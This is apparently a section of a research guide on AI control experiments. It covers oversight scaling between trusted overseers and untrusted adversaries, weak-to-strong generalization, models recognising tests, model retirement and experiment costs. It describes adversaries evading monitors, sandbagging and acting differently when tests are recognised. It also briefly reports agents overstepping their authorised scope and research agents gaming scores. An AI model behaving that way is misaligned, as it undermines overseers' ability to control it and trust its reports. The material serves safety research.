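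The judge's slope may also be misleading. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and a stronger judge may be able to answer more of the questions on its own. It could then do better without being any better at weighing arguments. With only twenty questions, the 95% margin of error for a single pair of models with a success rate near 50% would also be large, at about 22 percentage points. Combining many pairs reduces the error, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions, since every pair was tested on the same ones.

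### The other three games

The other games are Mafia (a party game about a hidden traitor), Backdoor Code (a programming game) and Wargames (a simulated crisis at an AI company). In Mafia and Wargames, the overseer's slope was steeper than the adversary's, so equal gains in general ability on both sides favored the overseer.

The programming game showed the opposite pattern. Overseers had higher ratings than adversaries among the models tested, but adversaries' ratings rose faster with general ability. If both trends continue, adversaries will eventually overtake overseers of equal general ability.

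Suppose both models have the same general rating, and the overseer's role rating starts 200 points above the adversary's. The overseer's slope is 0.5 and the adversary's is 1, so each general point adds half a point to the overseer's role rating and one point to the adversary's. The overseer succeeds 76% of the time at first, 50% after both models gain 400 general points, and 24% after they gain 800. The gap in general ability is zero throughout, so experimenters can't use that gap alone to predict how well oversight will work. They also need to know how capable both models are.

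Control experiments usually use programming tasks, so this is the most worrying of the four games. But it is only one game, and the crossing point lies beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested.

### Overseeing in steps

A developer could try to cross a wide gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger untrusted model. If this succeeds, the developer treats the stronger model as trusted, has it oversee a still stronger one, and repeats the process until it reaches the model it wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls it bootstrapping.

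Each step covers a smaller gap and is therefore more likely to succeed, but the whole arrangement works only if every step does. Suppose both slopes are 1, the total gap in general rating is D, and the overseer's role has an advantage of A points when the two models are equally capable. If n equal steps cover the gap and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

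If an overseer is 400 points weaker than the model it oversees but its role gives it a 400-point advantage, the two cancel out and a single step of oversight succeeds half the time. Splitting the gap into two steps makes each overseer only 200 points weaker than the model it oversees, so the same advantage puts it 200 points ahead and it succeeds 76% of the time. Both steps succeed 58% of the time (0.76²). With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed 56% of the time.

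| Steps | Gap 400, advantage 400 | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 800, advantage 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% | 32% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% | 33% |

When the overseer lacks the advantage, extra steps make oversight worse. The overseer is the weaker player at every step, however small, so each one mainly adds another opportunity to fail. Engels and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that a single step was best when the adversary's role had the advantage.

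Steps help most when the gap is wide and the overseer's role has a large advantage. In some simulated cases, they raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. As the advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps for a gap of D points approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is about 2 for a 400-point gap and 9 for a 1,500-point gap. With the moderate advantage in the last column of the table, four steps more than triple the chance of success at an 800-point gap, but it remains well below what two steps achieve at 400 points. Better safeguards, which increase the overseer's advantage, would probably help more than additional steps.

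Engels and colleagues also applied this method to the slopes they had measured. At a gap of 400 general points, with the best number of steps for each game, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% (Wargames) and 13.5% in the other three games.

Debate's 51.7% success rate is less than two points above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. A random overseer almost never wins the other games, and this difference in rules mostly explains why Debate looks about four or five times as safe as they do.

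All four figures are extrapolations, because no two models in the study were 400 points apart. The general ratings of the 14 models ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, a difference of 274 points. The calculation also assumes that the lines do not plateau.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the overseers at successive steps share strengths and blind spots, success at one step makes success at the next more likely, and the true chance is higher than the formula gives. But an undetected failure could damage later steps. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, so they have no data on this.

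A more basic problem is that the method assumes a model becomes trustworthy once the previous overseer has succeeded. In a game, the overseer only stops the adversary from winning, which doesn't change the adversary's aims. A control experiment likewise shows that safeguards blocked a harmful action, not that the model is fit to oversee another one. A developer would need some additional method, such as training or a reliable test of the model's aims, before promoting it to overseer.

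Even the best figures here fall far short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that US policy limits damage to a nuclear reactor's core to less than one case per 10,000 years of operation. A year of operation isn't equivalent to a game, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. An overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 Elo points in its role to fail only once in 10,000 games.

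### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used the weaker model to help train the stronger one instead of checking its work. They wanted an analogy for the time when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, with the weaker model standing in for the people.

The experiment has three steps. The researchers first train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then train a large model on those labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gives its ceiling. They measure the result as performance gap recovered:

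PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to about ten million. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. The strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the effect of the gap varied by task.

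| Task | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | positive | above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest strong models |
| Chess puzzles | can exceed 0.4 | close to 0 with the smallest supervisors |
| Preferred replies | almost never above 0.2 | usually about 0.1 |

For a given supervisor, a larger strong model recovered more of the gap on the language datasets and less of it on chess. The language tasks were probably easier because the largest models already knew how to do them. On many of these tasks, five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as further training, so the supervisor only had to show the model which of its abilities to use.

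Even if the performance gap recovered (PGR) stays constant, the strong model can fall further short of its ceiling as the gap grows. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the PGR is 0.5. A strong model with a ceiling of 70% will reach 65%, five points short of its ceiling, while one with a ceiling of 90% will reach 75%, which is 15 points short. PGR is also unreliable when the gap is very small. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor's score, a one-point error in the strong model's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

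Wide gaps also made the strong model more prone to learning the supervisor's mistakes during training. On the reply task, performance often rose and then fell before the model had seen all the data once. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. Larger models still copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes overall than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers.

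Burns and colleagues got much better results at wide gaps by rewarding the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when the weak labels disagreed. On the language datasets, this raised the median PGR for the widest gap from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller strong models, and it did not help on some datasets.

They also tried crossing the gap in steps, using two models of intermediate size. Each model learned from the one below it and then labelled examples for the one above. This clearly improved results on chess, where small gaps had worked much better than large ones. It helped only slightly on the language datasets in early tests, and not at all on the reply task. As in the calculations for nested oversight, adding steps is worthwhile only if the smaller gaps make each step much more likely to work.

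### Later work on weak-to-strong generalization

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that researchers still use the same set-up and measure, but some later results are less favourable to wide gaps. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested image recognition with AlexNet, an early neural network, as the supervisor. The strong model recovered much of the gap when the supervisor's performance was close to its ceiling of 0.74, and steadily less as the supervisor got worse. This resembles the chess results more than the language results.

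*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds, which suggest that the strong model is limited mainly by the quality of its weak supervisor and by too much training on the weak labels. The second limit fits with the decline that Burns and colleagues saw during training. The supervisor's quality includes its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right, so a supervisor that is often wrong but well calibrated may be more useful than its accuracy suggests.

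In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues showed how much the result can depend on the training method (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They used two open-weight models, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better methods. After five days and about $18,000, the best method reached 0.97.

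The gap between the two models was the same in both cases, so a curve relating PGR to the gap describes a particular method. A poor result at a wide gap may only mean that nobody has found a good method yet.

The 0.97 figure needs some caution because the agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, which let them tune their methods to the test. They also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, though the researchers disqualified those entries. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the gain was only half a point, which could have been noise. They think they may not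 have drawn out enough of what the larger model knew.

The choice of models also reflects a lower limit on the supervisor's ability. Anthropic explains that the team wanted a substantial gap but needed a small model that did better than random guessing on the tasks. Labels from a supervisor that did no better would have contained nothing to learn from.

### Applying these results to control experiments

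Neither line of research gives a formula for how a control result will change as models improve. Their results can't be put on the same scale, because Engels and colleagues measured the gap in Arena points and Burns and colleagues in training compute.

Weak-to-strong generalization is the more distant of the two, since its strong model makes mistakes because it was trained on poor labels, not because it is trying to defeat its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also list ways their set-up may be too easy even for its own purpose. Their models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which already included examples of good performance on the tasks, while a superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to bring out. Future models may also be better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes.

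Engels and colleagues studied adversaries, but only in simple games. They instructed the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, because developers don't let outsiders fine-tune many closed models in this way. They acknowledge that this may understate what a determined adversary could do. They left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of Wargames because it refused to play so often.

Using Arena ratings adds another source of error. A model that voters rate above its real ability will look weak for its rating in both roles, and a few such models can noticeably change a slope based on 14 points.

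Researchers also cannot check the predictions against experience. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. It adds that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that control techniques make it safe to deploy a possibly misaligned model.

The qualitative findings are more believable than the percentages. Overseers and adversaries plausibly improve at different rates, which depend on the task, and tests with very weak models plausibly miss this. The 9.4% success rate is much less certain because it is an estimate for a gap nobody tested.

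Engels and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement in real control settings. A control team could do this by testing several adversaries against several overseers. Four of each would make 16 pairs, enough for a rough estimate of both slopes if the models are above the floor. A single pair gives only one success rate, so it can't show what would happen with a stronger adversary.

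## Do results still hold for the next generation of models?

A measured failure rate usually does not hold for the next generation, because it describes one pair of models and developers soon replace both. Test environments, statistical methods and well-explained comparisons between safeguards can last longer, though they need upkeep.

Numerical results from control experiments go out of date quickly, as the 2023 pair of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 shows. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra is about 41 points above GPT-4, which was probably 7 to 13 points above GPT-3.5. Since 2023, the frontier has therefore advanced by three to six times the gap between the two models in the first control paper. The rate at which GPT-4 got past GPT-3.5 is now mainly a historical fact about that pair.

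### What can last

METR's time-horizon tasks give an idea of how a test environment ages. In January 2026, ten months after their release, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, leaving 60% unchanged. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or ways for a model to score well without doing the work.

METR's revision changed the results even for old models. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Over the long run, horizons doubled about every 196 days on both task sets, but METR had reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. For later models alone, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

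An environment can also become too easy, because a strong current model no longer does better than a weaker one on most short programming exercises. Experimenters can keep the software and add harder tasks, as long as the software remains available. OpenAI is closing its evaluation platform on 30 November 2026, so any team that built its environment there has to move it.

Statistical methods depend least on which models are tested. The pass@k formula from 2021 works for any model that writes code. The choice of method still matters. METR estimates that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Later researchers can try a different curve only if they have the underlying data, which METR publishes.

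A comparison between two safeguards is more likely to hold for later models if the reason for the result doesn't depend on how strong the models are. For example, if one design works better because the trusted model reviews every change instead of one in ten, it will probably still work better with new models. If it worked better only because GPT-4 made careless mistakes, a better adversary could reverse the result.

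### New kinds of ability

New models can do things that older experiments could not test. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, so an experiment in 2023 could reveal little about an adversary that works steadily for a day. The failure rate from such an experiment is valid only for harm that a model can do in a short task.

A new ability can also break the test itself. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes test software that stopped waiting before such models had finished. Whole families of models looked unreachable, and nobody could tell from the original records whether the model, the provider or the software was at fault. In a control experiment, a run in which the adversary ran out of time would count as harmless, making the safeguards look better than they are.

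Old models can be equally hard to run in new tests. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models in January. It left out GPT-3.5, which would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. GPT-3.5 was the trusted model in the first control paper, so researchers who want to compare it with a new trusted model would face the same problem.

### Models that recognise tests

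Newer models are also better at telling a test from real work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models several questions about where each of 746 records of chats and agent sessions came from. Of these records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more like a test than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

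The scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. OpenAI's models improved from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Small differences are less reliable, because using a fixed set of questions instead of choosing them for each model could lower a score by as much as 0.08, more than OpenAI's improvement of 0.05.

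A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent test and deployment prompts differently internally, but this doesn't show that they behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

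Control experiments are less exposed to this problem than tests of a model's intentions are, but an adversary that knows the stakes aren't real might still act more boldly than it would in deployment.

The trusted model could also distort the result by looking harder for flaws when it recognises a test. Suppose it catches 70% of flaws in tests it recognises and 50% the rest of the time, including in deployment. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 54%. If its successor recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate is 68%. The successor looks better but would still catch only 50% of flaws in deployment. Experimenters can reduce this effect by planting a few flaws in a large amount of ordinary work.

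### When the old models are gone

When a developer withdraws an old model, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat the experiments that used it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown dates for the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the company offered through its API.

| Version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 4 January 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March and June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
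| GPT-4 32k (for longer texts) | 6 June 2025 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo previews, November 2023 and January 2024 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |

OpenAI also lists the November 2023 preview under 23 October, but a user on the company's developer forum reported in the thread *Deprecation notice* that the preview had already stopped working after the March date. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had the October date.

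By November, none of these models was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so the 2023 pair has almost certainly gone from its standard API. Researchers may still be able to use them, because OpenAI sometimes provides dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and other companies that host the same models set their own dates. Microsoft, for example, planned to keep one June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo until 30 April 2025, more than seven months after OpenAI shut it down.

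Models may not stay available as long in future. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was available for three years, but OpenAI is due to withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

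In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but not to keep the models available. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, but the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It has made one exception so far. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, remains available to paying users and to researchers who ask for API access. The company doesn't promise to do the same for other models.

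Model retirement also makes results harder to reproduce in other fields. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 uses of language models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of those uses, the model had a retirement date no later than two years after the paper came out. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. The 42% figure is probably too low now, because GPT-4o, the second most used model, had no retirement date at the time of the count.

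The provider withdrew four of the eight model versions used in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* only a month after the experiments.

Rerunning old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helps link experiments, even though the question is how safeguards work with current models. If a new pair of models has a higher failure rate than an old pair, the cause may be the models or changes in the tasks and software. Running the old pair in the new environment would help to separate these explanations. METR did this for some models, and ran two of them on its new tasks shortly before they became unavailable.

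Open-weight models avoid most of the difficulty of replicating results after a model is withdrawn, because anyone with a copy can keep it. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) identifies model withdrawal as the only obstacle to replication specific to using language models, and suggests including open models for comparison. In a control experiment, an open-weight trusted model would keep at least one of the two models available.

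### Greenblatt's case for today's models

If results age this quickly, that is an argument for saving the effort for later models. Ryan Greenblatt, lead author of the first control paper, calls this argument "mostly right" in *AIs at the current capability level may be important* (May 2025). But he gives two reasons why models about as capable as those of 2025 could still matter once AI poses a serious risk to humanity.

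His first reason is that the best trusted models may still be near that level. Developers may not be able to build much stronger models and stay confident that those models aren't scheming. Greenblatt expects trusted models to improve a lot, but thinks it plausible that they won't, especially if dangerous AI arrives soon. If they don't, practising with current models would be direct preparation, and he suggests that researchers could even use current models to oversee people playing the untrusted model.

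Trusted models would also be useful in other experiments. To test a method for detecting bad aims, researchers can train such aims into one copy of a model and see whether the method distinguishes it from an unmodified copy. This works only if the unmodified copy doesn't already have bad aims. Trusted models could also help reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. If scores rise steadily with size among trusted models but suddenly level off in a larger untrusted one, the larger model may be sandbagging.

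His second reason is that computing power for experiments may become the main limit on safety research once AI systems do most of the work, which would favour small models. Today the main limit is human labour.

He illustrates this with an experiment that needs 1 million forward passes, each a single run of an input through the model. An AI researcher needs 1,000 passes to set it up. It might be worth putting ten times as much effort into finding an equally informative experiment with a model that takes a hundredth as much compute to run. If a pass takes one unit of compute for both the AI researcher and the full-size model, the totals are as follows.

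| | Full-size model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher's work | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Running the experiment | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,001,000 | 20,000 |

The small version costs about a fiftieth as much, so even if it were only half as informative, it would provide about 25 times as much information for the same money. Greenblatt warns that real trade-offs are less simple and that extra work won't fully recover the value of a larger experiment. Still, he thinks most of the useful safety work done before human effort stops mattering could come from models no stronger than the best of 2025.

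Anthropic's later automated study of weak-to-strong generalization is consistent with this, since its agents worked on small models. But the study also supports the objection that findings on small models may not transfer. Its results did not hold on a production model, as The Decoder emphasised.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is more encouraging. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That size difference is modest compared with the hundredfold difference in running costs in Greenblatt's example.

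In a control experiment, the first reason applies only to the trusted model. If trusted models stay at the level of 2025 while untrusted ones improve, the gap will widen and old failure rates will become less relevant. GPT-5 came out three months after Greenblatt's post, and a year later it was about 17 points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index. His argument is therefore a reason to learn how to get good oversight from models at the 2025 level, but not to rely on the failure rates measured with them.

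Future small models will also differ from current models of similar ability, because developers will train them with different data and methods. Greenblatt accepts that test environments will have to change to some extent. If the first dangerous AI system isn't a language model, research on today's language models may help much less.

### Misbehaviour that nobody assigned

In 2026, several frontier agents acted outside their authorised scope, although nobody had told them to play an adversary. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

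This strengthens the case for control experiments in one respect. Their results apply if a model acts harmfully, which is now harder to dismiss as hypothetical. If a developer triples its estimate of the chance that its model is scheming, its estimate of the overall risk also triples, even with the same safeguards. But acting outside an authorised scope doesn't prove scheming, so it isn't clear how much a developer should raise its estimate.

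The incidents also expose a weakness of role-played tests, in which the red team chooses the harmful aim and the experimenters decide in advance what counts as harm. An agent that goes too far on its own may do something neither group thought of. It might be less careful than an assigned adversary and easier to catch, or it might do damage in a part of the system that the trusted model doesn't review. A low failure rate against the assigned adversary doesn't show which is more likely.

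Developers can supplement role-play with staged tests, in which the model gets an ordinary assignment and an opportunity to overstep. Anthropic has since added one in which the task can't be solved within the permitted scope. These tests show what a model does without being told to misbehave, but their results are much more vulnerable than a control experiment's to the model recognizing that it is being tested. Records of real incidents avoid that problem. A blue team can use them to check whether its safeguards would have caught what the agents did, though a handful of incidents is too few to estimate a rate.

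### What a report should record

Later readers can judge an old result only if they know which models, tasks and settings produced it. Wolfrath and colleagues compare a model's exact version to the lot number of a drug in a clinical trial. "GPT-4" isn't specific enough, since OpenAI lists several versions with that name. Providers may change a model without announcing it, so the date of the runs matters too.

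| What to record | What it lets a later reader do |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of both models and dates of the runs | Identify the pair, or find the closest substitute |
| General capability scores, with the edition of the index, and scores on the task | Compare the gap with that of a newer pair |
| How often the adversary did the task, pursued its aim and got past the overseer | See which part of the result a new model would change |
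| How much sound work the trusted model accepted and how much flawed work it rejected | Check that it was a competent reviewer |
| Prompts, tools, reasoning settings, time limits, refusals and timeouts | Separate failures of the model from failures of the set-up |
| How well both models recognise the environment as a test | Judge how far the result applies to deployment |
| Results for every run, and for an open-weight comparison pair | Reanalyse the data and repeat part of the experiment |

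Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores alongside other results. The test software can also affect results. METR estimated GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks at 9.2 minutes with one test framework and 6 minutes with another.

Separate figures for each stage of a run are especially useful. If a report gives only an overall failure rate of 12%, a reader with a stronger adversary can do little with it. If it also shows that the old adversary did the task in 30% of runs, pursued its aim in 80% of those, and got past the overseer in half of the runs where it pursued its aim, the reader can replace the 30% with the new adversary's figure. If the new adversary does the task 90% of the time, the expected failure rate becomes 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 36%. Even that is probably too low, since stronger adversaries are harder to catch, but the reader would know not to rely on the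 original 12%.

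## What does an experiment cost?

A control experiment on short programming tasks may need only a few thousand dollars' worth of model use, while one on tasks that take a skilled person days could need millions. In either case, the total is

cost = runs × (adversary + trusted model + grading) + elicitation + tasks + staff

The terms in brackets are costs per run. The number of runs is the number of tasks, times the number of repeats per task, times the number of set-ups the experimenters compare.

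### One run

Developers charge for models by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If the adversary reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000, it costs

0.2 × $4 + 0.01 × $20 = $0.80 + $0.20 = $1.00

The input is so much larger because an agent rereads the whole record at every step. Suppose the brief is 5,250 tokens long and the model takes 20 steps, writing 500 tokens at each. Ignoring what its tools return, it reads 5,250 tokens at the first step, 5,750 at the second and so on, or 200,000 in all. Over 40 steps it would read 600,000 tokens and the run would cost $2.80, so doubling the number of steps nearly triples the cost.

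Caching reduces this cost a lot. The developer stores the part of the record that the model has already read and charges less when the model reads it again. With Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and rereading it costs $0.20. Only 14,750 input tokens in the 20-step run are new, so the cost falls from $1.00 to about $0.31. The calculations below keep the $1 figure because tool output and longer briefs will offset some of the saving.

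The trusted model can cost much less or much more than the adversary. The table assumes it writes 1,000 tokens per review and reads either the finished record once (about 15,000 tokens) or the growing record after each of the 20 steps (210,000 tokens in total).

| Trusted model | One review at the end | A review after every step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.002 | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.30 | $4.65 |

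Haiku 5.5 is a small model from the current generation, so a developer would need some reason to trust it. Developers know older models like Opus 4.1, from 2025, better, but Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for it, nearly four times the price of Opus 5.5. An experimenter who used Opus 4.1 to review every step would spend more on the trusted model than on the untrusted one. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, which would help with reviews of finished runs. This suits agents less well, since they would have to wait at every step.

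### Elicitation and grading

Before the main runs, the red team has to find prompts and tools that bring out the adversary's full ability. Trying 20 versions of the brief on 50 tasks takes 1,000 runs, or $1,000. The team also has to let the model spend enough on each task. In a METR chart discussed by the philosopher Toby Ord, performance rises with spending until it plateaus. Ord notes that METR's total spending was sometimes just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more than necessary. An experimenter with a tight budget may stop before the plateau and so test a weaker adversary than the model could be.

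Automatic tests cost almost nothing, but they can't grade everything. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which collects published evaluation costs, reports costs for PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Each attempt cost about $400 with OpenAI's o1. Grading it cost $66 with a small model as the judge and would have cost about $830 with o1, about twice as much as the attempt. Human grading is expensive even for short tasks. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each run adds $10 to a run that cost $1.

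### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the safeguards hold in every one of n runs. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the experimenters need 3,000 clean runs, and for 1 in 100,000 they need 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that planned 3,000 runs and saw one failure would need about 1,740 more runs, all clean, to make the same claim.

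The bound applies to whatever the experimenters count. If they want to know how often the overseer misses an attempt, only the runs in which the adversary made an attempt count. A strong adversary that makes an attempt in 72% of runs, as in the earlier example, would need about 4,170 runs to produce 3,000 attempts.

Comparing two safeguards takes a different calculation. The number of runs for each is

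n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of finding a real one (its power). Telling 5% from 2% takes about 585 runs per safeguard.

| Aim | Runs | Adversary's cost at $1 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 |
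| Show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 |
| Show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300,000 |
| Tell 5% from 2% | 2 × 585 | $1,170 |
| Tell 1% from 0.5% | 2 × 4,670 | $9,340 |
| Tell 5% from 4% | 2 × 6,740 | $13,480 |

It costs little to detect a large difference between safeguards but a lot to establish that a failure rate is very low. Many small experiments can't reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, though papers on them tend to report such differences.

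### Why repeating a task adds little

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but runs on the same task are not, because a task that hides a flaw well in one run will probably hide it well in the next. Suppose the safeguards always fail on one task in 200 and never on any other, so the true failure rate is 0.5%. A team that runs 100 tasks 30 times each has a 61% chance of picking none of the tasks on which the safeguards fail. It would then see 3,000 runs without a failure and report a failure rate below 0.1%. If the team instead ran 3,000 different tasks once each, the chance of seeing no failures would be about three in ten million.

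Most cases are less extreme. If each task has m runs and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then

effective runs = runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The same formula gives the number of independent judges in a panel. With 100 tasks, 30 runs each and a ρ of 0.2, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 440 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 150. More runs per task would add little, because the effective number can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 500 here. When no run fails, the experimenters can't estimate ρ from the data and have to assume a value.

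A ρ of 0.2 may be too low. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Hugging Face reports that performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed on all eight runs. If the runs were independent and the tasks equally hard, the agent would succeed every time on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The reported figure is much higher because the agent tends to succeed on the same tasks each time. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such clustering, a drop from 60% to 25% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4. But this estimate is for success at the ordinary task, and failures of oversight may cluster more or less.

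Experimenters comparing two safeguards can run both on the same tasks. This reduces the problem, because a task that is hard for one safeguard is often hard for the other.

New tasks are worth more than repeats, but somebody has to write them. If a task costs C to write and a run costs c, the cheapest number of repeats for a given precision is

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a task costs $200, a run costs $1 and ρ is 0.2, the cheapest design repeats each task about 28 times. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 690 tasks and 19,000 runs, and cost about $156,000. The simple formula would have put the cost at $3,000.

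Some tasks are far more expensive to prepare. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, based on unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said his team would have to buy information about these flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### A whole budget

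Suppose a team has 200 tasks and wants to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 2% one when comparing two safeguards. With six runs per task and a ρ of 0.2, each safeguard gets 1,200 runs, equivalent to 600 independent runs, which is just enough to detect the difference. The team also runs the adversary 1,200 times with no overseer, has Opus 5.5 grade all 3,600 runs, and has people check one run in 20. The salaries and the price of a task are assumptions.

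| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Adversary, two safeguards (2,400 runs) | $2,400 |
| Adversary, no overseer (1,200 runs) | $1,200 |
| Elicitation (1,000 runs) | $1,000 |
| Haiku 5.5 reviewing every step | about $75 |
| Opus 5.5 as grader ($0.08 a run) | about $290 |
| People checking 180 runs | $1,800 |
| Writing 200 tasks at $200 each | $40,000 |
| Two researchers for three months at $10,000 a month each | $60,000 |
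| Total | about $107,000 |

Model use costs about $5,000, less than 5% of the total. Cheaper tokens would barely reduce the cost of an experiment like this one, and a public set of good tasks would reduce it far more. Having Opus 4.1 review every step instead of Haiku 5.5 would add about $11,000, which would triple the cost of model use but raise the total by only a tenth.

### What large agent evaluations have cost

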